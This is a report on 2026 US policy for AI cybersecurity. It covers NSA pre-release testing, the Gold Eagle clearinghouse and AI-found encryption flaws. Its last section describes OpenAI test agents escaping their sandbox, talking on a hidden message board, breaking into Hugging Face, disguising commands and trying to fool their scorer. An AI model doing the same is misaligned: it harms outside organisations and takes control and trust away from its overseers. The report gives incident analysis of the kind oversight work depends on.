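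If a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public in November, it could give the government access from 1 September. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be much earlier than the public release that news stories often describe as the end point. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a company could offer the government a single week. The section doesn't specify what must happen if officials find a serious danger in that time, so the company could add safeguards, wait, or go ahead.

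Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These matter to companies because an unreleased model is valuable, and anyone who stole a version without safeguards could use it to cause harm. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the government could attract such thieves by gathering sensitive details about models in one place. The restriction on use may be just as important, because the NSA spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones and might have its own uses for a model it was only supposed to test. The White House left the exact conditions to the framework.

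The section ends with the bar on mandatory licensing and preclearance. But a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to challenge the decision in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

Under Biden's 2023 order, a company could check for itself whether it had passed the published computing threshold, and it had to report if it had. Now a company has to ask whether its model is covered, but it does not have to hand the model over.

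### CAISI publishes less

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government put the order into effect. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

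Other evidence partly supports the report, and there probably was a real restriction, with some exceptions. The month before the order, NIST had published CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. In July it also published a preliminary assessment by CAISI and AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, so CAISI's publications had not stopped completely. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the two institutes' finding that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But he also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

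Budd (2026), a Republican senator, also objected, asking the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure products. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

This division of labour seems sensible, because CAISI can publish its unclassified tests for others to check while the NSA covers what has to stay secret. If CAISI can't publish, though, the public won't see even the unclassified tests. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought that assessments under the order might build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

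### How voluntary the arrangement is

About two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the models went offline. Amazon had raised safety concerns about them with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic publicly dismissed Amazon's report. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated", but complained that Anthropic had communicated badly in both cases, according to Axios' *“They screwed us”: Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026).

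CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that CAISI's work had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. The NSA then joined the Commerce Department, the Treasury and White House offices in technical talks about how to handle jailbreaks. A source cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said this was far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally involve. The models were back online by early July.

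Section 3's bar on licensing could not prevent this, because it limits only what officials may do under that section. The government keeps its other powers, including export controls. According to Transformer, the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, though no law required approval.

These cases give some support to people who doubt that the framework is truly voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray predicted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that arrangements such as the 30-day preview "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". The Next Web went further and called the combination of secret tests, undisclosed thresholds and the preview a de facto gate.

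There seems to be no public case of the government punishing a company for staying out of the framework, so it is too early to call participation a requirement for releasing a model. But a company that saw what happened to Anthropic's models has a strong reason to cooperate, because a month of testing by officials would do it less harm than having to withdraw a product after launch. Cooperating does not guarantee, however, that it will avoid a withdrawal.

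### The August framework

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been ready by its deadline. The next day, staff from the White House and AI companies met to review it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. More than a month later, the White House still had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

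There is no official list of participants. According to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, the White House invited Anthropic to the meeting, and reportedly OpenAI and Google as well. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, also sent staff. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds Microsoft and Meta to the companies that would know the details. These reports don't show which companies have agreed to hand over a model. They also don't mention xAI, but reporters may not have learned of its involvement.

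Axios' sources said that the talks had covered openly released models but gave no details. A company can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the preview would be especially useful for these models if the developer waited for the results. But it isn't clear when the 30 days would end for a company that posts its weights for everyone at once, because it has no earlier release to trusted partners.

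Foreign developers are even harder to include. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, has no obvious reason to show the NSA its next model. The agency can test an open model as soon as it comes out, but attackers can use it just as soon. Khanna estimated that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind the best American ones. If so, American defenders have at most a few months to prepare for the capabilities that officials see during a preview, and the preview can take up to a month of that time.

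It is not publicly known whether any model has gone through the framework. The White House has not said when companies would start using it or how officials would report results, and no company seems to have named a model it submitted. A company may have submitted one under a nondisclosure agreement. CAISI's agreements have continued alongside the framework, and the two compare as follows.

| | CAISI's agreements | The framework under the order |
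|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | No official list |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and other security risks | Cyberattacks |
| Who assesses the model | CAISI, with help from other agencies | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials |
| Public | A short announcement, the number of evaluations and some reports | The text of the order |
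| Not public | The agreements and most results | The tests, the threshold, the terms and any results |

### The case for secrecy and its limits

The NSA has good reasons to keep its tests secret. As with DualChem, a developer could train a model on the tasks if they were public. Realistic tasks could also show foreign spies which of their methods the NSA knows about, or give criminals a list of attacks worth trying.

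Secrecy may also let the NSA build the tests of state-level hacking that AISI lacked in 2024. The agency knows what hostile states can do and has staff who can judge whether a model's attack would work against a real network, and few outsiders could help it much with such tests.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that secrecy is harder to defend when one agency both sets the threshold and applies it. The NSA's director has to consult other officials but doesn't have to follow their advice. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was drawing attention away from other risks, such as those to privacy and civil rights, by treating model safety as a matter of national security.

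Errors are likely even if everyone at the NSA is competent. AISI's early result on "Cooling Tower" and the trouble with o1's tools show how easily a test can understate a model's ability. The institutes described these problems publicly, so other testers could watch for them. If the NSA made a similar mistake on a classified system, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

Chance can also put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks and covers any model that solves at least 30 (60%), and that a model's results on the tasks are independent. A model that solves 55% of such tasks on average should fall below the threshold, but it will reach 30 about 29% of the time. A model that solves 65% on average should be above the threshold, but it will fall short about 19% of the time. With 200 tasks and a threshold of 120, the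 weaker model would reach the threshold only about 9% of the time.

If the NSA wrongly designates a harmless model, the developer may lose up to a month, though it can refuse to take part. Missing a dangerous model could be worse, because the government may never ask for a preview and the operators of power stations or hospitals may get no early access. A cautious agency would therefore set the threshold low or retest models that fall just short. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA does either.

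The tasks need secrecy much more than information about how the process works does. The NSA could say how many tasks it uses, how often it repeats them, how it handles borderline scores and how many models it has assessed without helping an attacker much. The exact threshold is a harder case because a developer might hold back a model's performance to stay just below it, but the number would mean little to someone who had never seen the tasks.

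Even with these figures, the public would have to trust the NSA's description of its own work. Someone with clearance and a degree of independence would need to look at the tests.

### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants that job to go to federally funded research and development centres. These are research organisations that the government pays, under long-term arrangements, for work it cannot easily do itself or buy from ordinary contractors. The Federation names four candidates with experience in AI and cybersecurity:

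- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate suitable centres as outside assessors, and cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. This resembles FedRAMP, the government's existing programme for buying cloud services, in which an outside assessor checks a service's security before an agency authorises it. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

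The main advantage of these centres is that they don't depend on AI companies for money. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they gain nothing from a finding that pleases a developer. They also have secure buildings and staff who can work with classified material, which most private firms that test models for AI companies would have to acquire.

The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have staff, facilities and Defense Department contracts. These reduce the starting cost, but the centres would still have to move people from other projects or hire more. The order provides no new money, as the Congressional Research Service noted, so an agency would have to cover the expense from its existing budget.

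The delay need not shorten the 30-day preview, because a centre could check the model before the preview starts, when officials decide whether the model is covered. But developers often change a model up to the last few weeks before release. If a centre took a month to check an early version, the version that reached the trusted partners might behave differently, and somebody would have to decide whether to test it again. Giving more people access to an unreleased model would also increase the risk that someone leaks or steals it.

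A bigger difficulty is that the centres are more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. The Federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, and in practice they are, but a centre that told the NSA its threshold was badly wrong would be criticising an important customer. The centres would probably be good at catching faulty tasks or careless statistics, and less good at challenging the NSA's judgement about how much risk to accept.

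One way to reduce this problem would be to have a different department pay. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, an earlier proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, suggested that the Commerce Department sponsor a new centre devoted to AI. This centre would have less reason to please the NSA. But the government would have to set it up, and building secure facilities and hiring enough people with clearances could take years.

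## 2026: finding and repairing software flaws together

A model that scores well on the NSA's classified benchmark could also be useful to defenders, because attackers and defenders both start by looking for vulnerabilities, mistakes in a program that let someone do things its makers never intended. Attackers then write code to exploit them, while defenders write patches to fix them. On 22 June 2026 the NSA posted a statement from the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand) warning that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk.

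Faster discovery helps attackers sooner than it helps defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it as soon as the exploit works. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else, and get it to everyone who runs the program. A hospital or water utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install the patch. Publishing a patch also exposes the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find it and then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

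Models were already adding to the backlog. Much critical infrastructure depends on open-source software, code that anyone may read and reuse, and many of its maintainers are volunteers. Maintainers told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-generated bug reports had overwhelmed them, and that some of the reports were startlingly accurate.

### Early access for defenders

Some AI companies have held back their most capable models so that selected partners could patch their own systems first, as Hadas Gold reported for CNN. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, giving early access to Project Glasswing, a coalition of companies from several industries. One month of scanning turned up 10,000 significant vulnerabilities, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, and Anthropic said some had gone unnoticed for decades.

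That figure counts discoveries, not repairs. Suppose that confirming, fixing and testing each flaw takes an engineer two days, which is optimistic for old or complicated code. With 20 working days in a month, clearing the backlog before the next month's findings arrived would take

10,000 × 2 ÷ 20 = 1,000 engineers

doing nothing else. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is aimed more at this slower part of the job. It combines GPT models with a system called Codex Security to make checking and repairing flaws more efficient.

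Early access helps more the sooner a partner finds the flaw. Suppose partners get a model 60 days before the public does, and a patch takes 100 days to write and install. If a partner finds a flaw on the first day, attackers using the public version have 40 days to exploit it. If the partner finds it on day 50, attackers have 90 days. Without early access, they would have at least 100. A company can't extend the head start indefinitely, because a rival may release a comparable model.

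The choice of partners affects many organisations that have no say in it, because those outside the coalition benefit only when a partner fixes software they also use. A company that maintains a popular operating system can protect millions of people with one patch, while a bank that fixes a flaw in its own payment system mainly protects itself and its customers.

### What a trusted partner receives and owes

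Under Executive Order 14409, a trusted partner receives a covered frontier model before its general release. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order lists no duties for partners. Its conditions on confidentiality and insider risk apply to the government's access, so a partner's obligations depend on its contract with the developer and perhaps on the unpublished August framework. A careful developer would at least limit which of a partner's employees could use the model and which systems they could scan. It would also want partners to report flaws in other people's software to someone who can fix them, because otherwise a partner could protect itself and leave other users exposed.

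The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order also gives no criteria for choosing partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. If a developer turned down a hospital, the hospital would not know whether the reason was its weak security, its small size or that it wasn't already a customer. The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. Under those criteria, a small team that maintains a program used by thousands of companies might rank ahead of a large bank.

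Developers could reasonably want some discretion, since they may have to act quickly and can't foresee every case. Security is a weaker argument for keeping the criteria private. Spies could use a list of partners to work out where to look for access to an unreleased model, but general criteria wouldn't help them do that.

Section 2 of the White House order is aimed at organisations that an AI company is unlikely to choose. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". But a utility with one computer technician could end up with a long list of flaws and too few staff to deal with them.

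### How Gold Eagle works

Section 2 also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it together, and companies take part voluntarily. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* infers from the Treasury's public statements that banks and other financial institutions will get attention first.

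The clearinghouse relies on the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform the government runs with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In August CISA added software to sort the growing number of reports before they become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

For example, many water utilities might use an open-source program to collect readings from their pumps. A flaw in that program might let anyone take over the computer it runs on by sending the program an overlong message.

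**Discovery.** A security firm finds the flaw while scanning the program with a frontier model. Gold Eagle is supposed to coordinate scanning so that firms don't all examine the same program and leave others unchecked.

After the firm reports the flaw, Gold Eagle checks whether it is real. This check matters more when models write the reports, because they can invent findings, as Claude did during the GTG-1002 campaign. A maintainer can waste a day on a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist.

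**Removal of duplicates.** Several firms may report the same flaw. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and ten teams each find 200 of them, independently and at random. The chance that all ten miss a particular flaw is 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, so together they find about 893 different flaws. They send 2,000 reports, so about 1,107 (55%) are duplicates. Teams using the same model would probably overlap even more. Merging the reports saves the maintainer from reading about the same flaw several times.

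**Priority.** Someone then has to decide how urgent the flaw is. A flaw that attackers can reach over the internet should normally come before one that requires physical access, and one they are already exploiting should come before either. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* wants the clearinghouse to add this kind of context and rank patches "at machine speed".

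**Repair.** If the report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE. In coordinated disclosure, the finder normally keeps the details private while the maintainer, who here might be one volunteer with a full-time job, prepares a patch. Gold Eagle can put the volunteer in touch with people who can help, but it mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix flaws, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains.

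**Distribution.** Gold Eagle is also meant to get validated information to software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure faster, according to Mondaq. CISA can issue a binding directive ordering civilian federal agencies to install a patch, but the water utilities in this example would decide for themselves whether to install it. Agencies can also warn everyone at once, as the NSA did on 21 October when it recommended critical patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

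The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. It gave no figures for reports received or flaws repaired, and did not name the participating companies. Anthropic has said it will take part.

### Would another clearinghouse help?

A month after Gold Eagle's launch, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

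The most basic problem is a shortage of engineers, which a better queue doesn't solve. Aaron Mitchell, who runs the software-security company HeroDevs, told TechTarget that engineers couldn't keep up with either the number of findings or the changes needed to keep upgrading software. The executive order does little about this. It tells the White House budget office to look for grant money for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, although models have already made detection much easier. It also expands a federal hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, which could help agencies but not the volunteer with the pump software.

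Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf worried that a flood of raw, automated alerts would wear out the people who install patches and leave them unsure where to start. He wanted Gold Eagle to support and fund defenders. Joshua Copeland, cybersecurity director at the software company Crescendo, said Gold Eagle needed duplicate detection, minimum standards of evidence and independent technical checks. CISA's August software is supposed to handle duplicates and validation, so the government has taken up at least part of his list, though the software may not do either well.

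Participants also have to trust the clearinghouse with dangerous information. Fordham pointed out that a central store of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for foreign spies. The White House did not explain in its announcement how companies would join or how the government would protect what they sent, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Some participants may hesitate because the NSA, which the Treasury had to consult in setting up the clearinghouse, could have its own use for an unrepaired flaw. A public rule on who may see reports before a patch is ready, and for what purpose, would help.

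Legal risk could also put companies off, because Gold Eagle depends on the liability protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which are still temporary. Consumer Finance Monitor also says that bank regulators may eventually mention Gold Eagle in their guidance. A bank that stayed out might then have to explain why to its examiners, even though the programme is voluntary.

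Gold Eagle also overlaps with private programmes, some of which have the same AI companies as members or supporters.

| Programme | Who runs it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Letting selected companies find flaws with Mythos |
| Daybreak | OpenAI | Checking and repairing flaws with GPT models |
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others | Helping open-source developers identify and handle flaws |
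| Athena | Chainguard, with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others | Coordinating reports of flaws in open-source software |
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department | Coordinating scanning, checking and repair across industries |

CISA describes Gold Eagle as a supplement to this work. That is reasonable if the programmes exchange reports. If they don't, a volunteer could receive reports of the same flaw from three clearinghouses, because each would remove duplicates only from its own reports.

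The best argument for a government clearinghouse is that it can draw on information from many industries. A bank knows which flaws threaten banks, but CISA also works with power companies, hospitals and water utilities, and the NSA may know which flaws foreign hackers are preparing to use. An agency could move the pump software up the list without saying why, much as NNSA did when it corrected Anthropic's nuclear classifier. This would be useful even if Gold Eagle never found a flaw itself. To judge whether it works, outsiders would need to know how long serious flaws take to go from report to installed patch and whether that time is getting shorter, since they could learn very little from the number of reports received.

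### When the flaw is in the encryption

A weakness in an encryption method is harder to repair than a bug in one program. Thousands of programs may rely on the same method, and both ends of a connection have to support a replacement before they can use it.

In late November 2026, rumours spread for two weeks that an AI model had secretly broken widely used encryption. Some made false claims about RSA, one of the most common methods. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer encryption. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes the results, which came from an internal research version of Claude. One paper sets out new methods that a quantum computer could use to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand such machines. The other three support the security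 of lattice-based encryption. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers, but none can yet break encryption in practice. Even on a quantum computer, the new attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

Two days later the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They also expected criminals and hostile states to get similar capabilities, and urged government and industry to upgrade faster.

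According to The Paypers, the agencies did not say which encryption was affected and gave no timetable or technical requirements. Their conclusion is also narrow, because an attack that worked against only a few systems or needed another year's work would not be "immediate and widespread".

It is also unclear whether the statement was about Anthropic's lattice papers. The agencies want everyone to move to post-quantum encryption, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. These include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the advice would be strange if the only problem were a weakness in those two standards. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but couldn't share all the details. According to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common older methods, was at risk.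 This suggests, but doesn't prove, that at least some of the undisclosed discoveries concern the older methods.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography researcher, told people not to panic. He thought the warnings strengthened the case for moving faster, but he considered it an unsupported hypothesis that anyone had broken standard elliptic curves. Geller (2026) found in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that other experts also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

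The two halves of that advice are consistent because spies can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years and will take four years to replace its encryption. The last records it sends under the old method must stay secret until 4 + 10 = 14 years from now. An attack that becomes practical in year 12 would expose them, even though the hospital finished its upgrade eight years earlier.

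In a separate advisory the same day, the NSA told owners, operators and suppliers of national-security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It also told them to isolate and monitor anything they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Some equipment may never be fixable, because the built-in keys and signatures a device uses to check its own software can be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, according to an NSA warning reported in International Business Times UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'*.

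Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the move in a joint statement. Cloudflare brought its own deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. It said 73% of browser connections to its network already used post-quantum encryption but still relied on older methods to prove who was at the other end.

The companies and agencies had good reason to withhold the details while so many systems remained exposed, but doing so also caused problems. Some experts blamed Anthropic's initial silence for the panic in November, and the December warnings left businesses that had not been briefed guessing which systems to replace first. Hackers also have reason to steal an unpublished attack. CBS News pointed out that AI companies have proved vulnerable to hackers, so any code-breaking method they keep secret could still reach the people they are trying to keep it from.

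## Summer 2026: investigating incidents caused by AI agents

In the summer of 2026, AI companies also had to investigate break-ins carried out by agents they were testing or training. No person had ordered these break-ins, whereas a threat assessment normally starts with a person who wants to do harm. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed such cases. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands of them.

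When an AI company's own agent breaks into someone else's computer systems, the company holds much of the evidence, largely decides how much of it others see, and may be liable for the damage. This differs from cases where a criminal misuses the company's model, in which the company can warn the victim as a bystander.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they exploited software flaws to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13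 July they used exposed passwords to help them break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The research model did most of the damage.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, noticed the message board, and advised that the run could continue. By 5 July, agents had taken administrator control of shared software and overloaded it until it failed. OpenAI took the software offline and fixed the flaw it had found. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

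Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, went further and accused the company of knowing about the agents' behaviour and letting the tests continue, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Some OpenAI staff clearly did know, but the company maintains that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board and what it meant. If so, the warning reached one team but not the people who could have stopped the tests.

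Hugging Face was the first to identify the break-in, when its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort alarms, flagged it. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents, but did not know which model was behind them. The attacking models were running with reduced safeguards. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers.

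The two companies linked the Hugging Face incident to OpenAI's agents by comparing passwords. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later a separate alarm at OpenAI led its staff to files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords in those files. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those passwords during its own response to the incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded the same day that its agents were probably responsible and told the public on 21 July.

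OpenAI also told the authorities, though it has not published the date. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* quotes an unnamed source who said the company had been in contact with the US government since it learned of the breach. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July. There seems to be no public record of a federal agency examining the agents' logs. In September Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the safety of its models. OpenAI responded by pointing to its published report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

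Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences.

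### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

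The investigators' access improved over time. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they would reveal little about agents that had stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set, chosen by searching for agents that had used the message board. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether important agents were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board.

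About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had a task that was impossible to solve as intended because the flaw they had to exploit was not exploitable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

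Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got each answer. They divided up the work of fooling the scorer, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

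In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described models going to extreme lengths to steal the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood found that the agents were mostly looking for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's August account still lists the search for solutions as a primary cause, so the two versions don't fully agree. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answer keys better would not, by itself, give agents any less reason to attack the scorer.

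The transcripts also show agents recognising that Hugging Face was outside their task and carrying on anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as different ones, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

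### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in spread, and how well the company investigated it. It also left out the agents' activity during training in May and their takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The report therefore cannot answer Hawley's question about who at OpenAI knew what.

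The investigators also could not question the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI told them it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. The investigators had no direct access to the company's systems and had to ask for each set of data.

A more unusual weakness was that the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself carried out roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. They did this because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out. The overall numbers are probably more reliable than the anecdotes, because the investigators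 could check many of the numbers against the message board.

OpenAI also had some control over what the public could read. It could remove any non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected some decisions during editing, but it stood by its findings. Refusing a fee removed one reason to go easy on OpenAI, but METR still depends on companies to invite it in for future investigations.

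According to Johnson, critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, and ask why they don't use established security firms. OpenAI did use one, CrowdStrike, which worked with the company's outside lawyers and helped it check what the agents had done on the networks. A security firm is better qualified for that job, but METR and Redwood have more experience working out why an agent acted as it did. A reader made a stronger criticism in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong. The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, a standard CrowdStrike would not have met either.

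### A contractor's error and a late warning

At Hugging Face, the agents broke through working controls. In hacking tests arranged by Irregular, an outside contractor, a misconfiguration let models reach real companies' systems. Models in these tests may have instructions to attack whatever they find, so they can cause harm without exceptional skill or persistence once the barrier around the test fails.

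An outside tester running a powerful model with its safeguards switched off needs security as good as the developer's. Precautions can also be missed because each side assumes the other has taken them. The developer may assume that the tester has sealed off the test network, and the tester may assume that the developer is monitoring the model.

The other case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access to Medicare in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. On 28 July, OpenAI had promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. It had told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion and made it public. An organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion depends much more on the AI company, because it has no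 reason to check its records or change its passwords until someone alerts it.

### The agencies define a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. CAISI developed the practices with the NSA and CISA. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw on NIST's existing advice on cybersecurity incidents, CAISI's experience of testing models, and comments from members of a NIST consortium.

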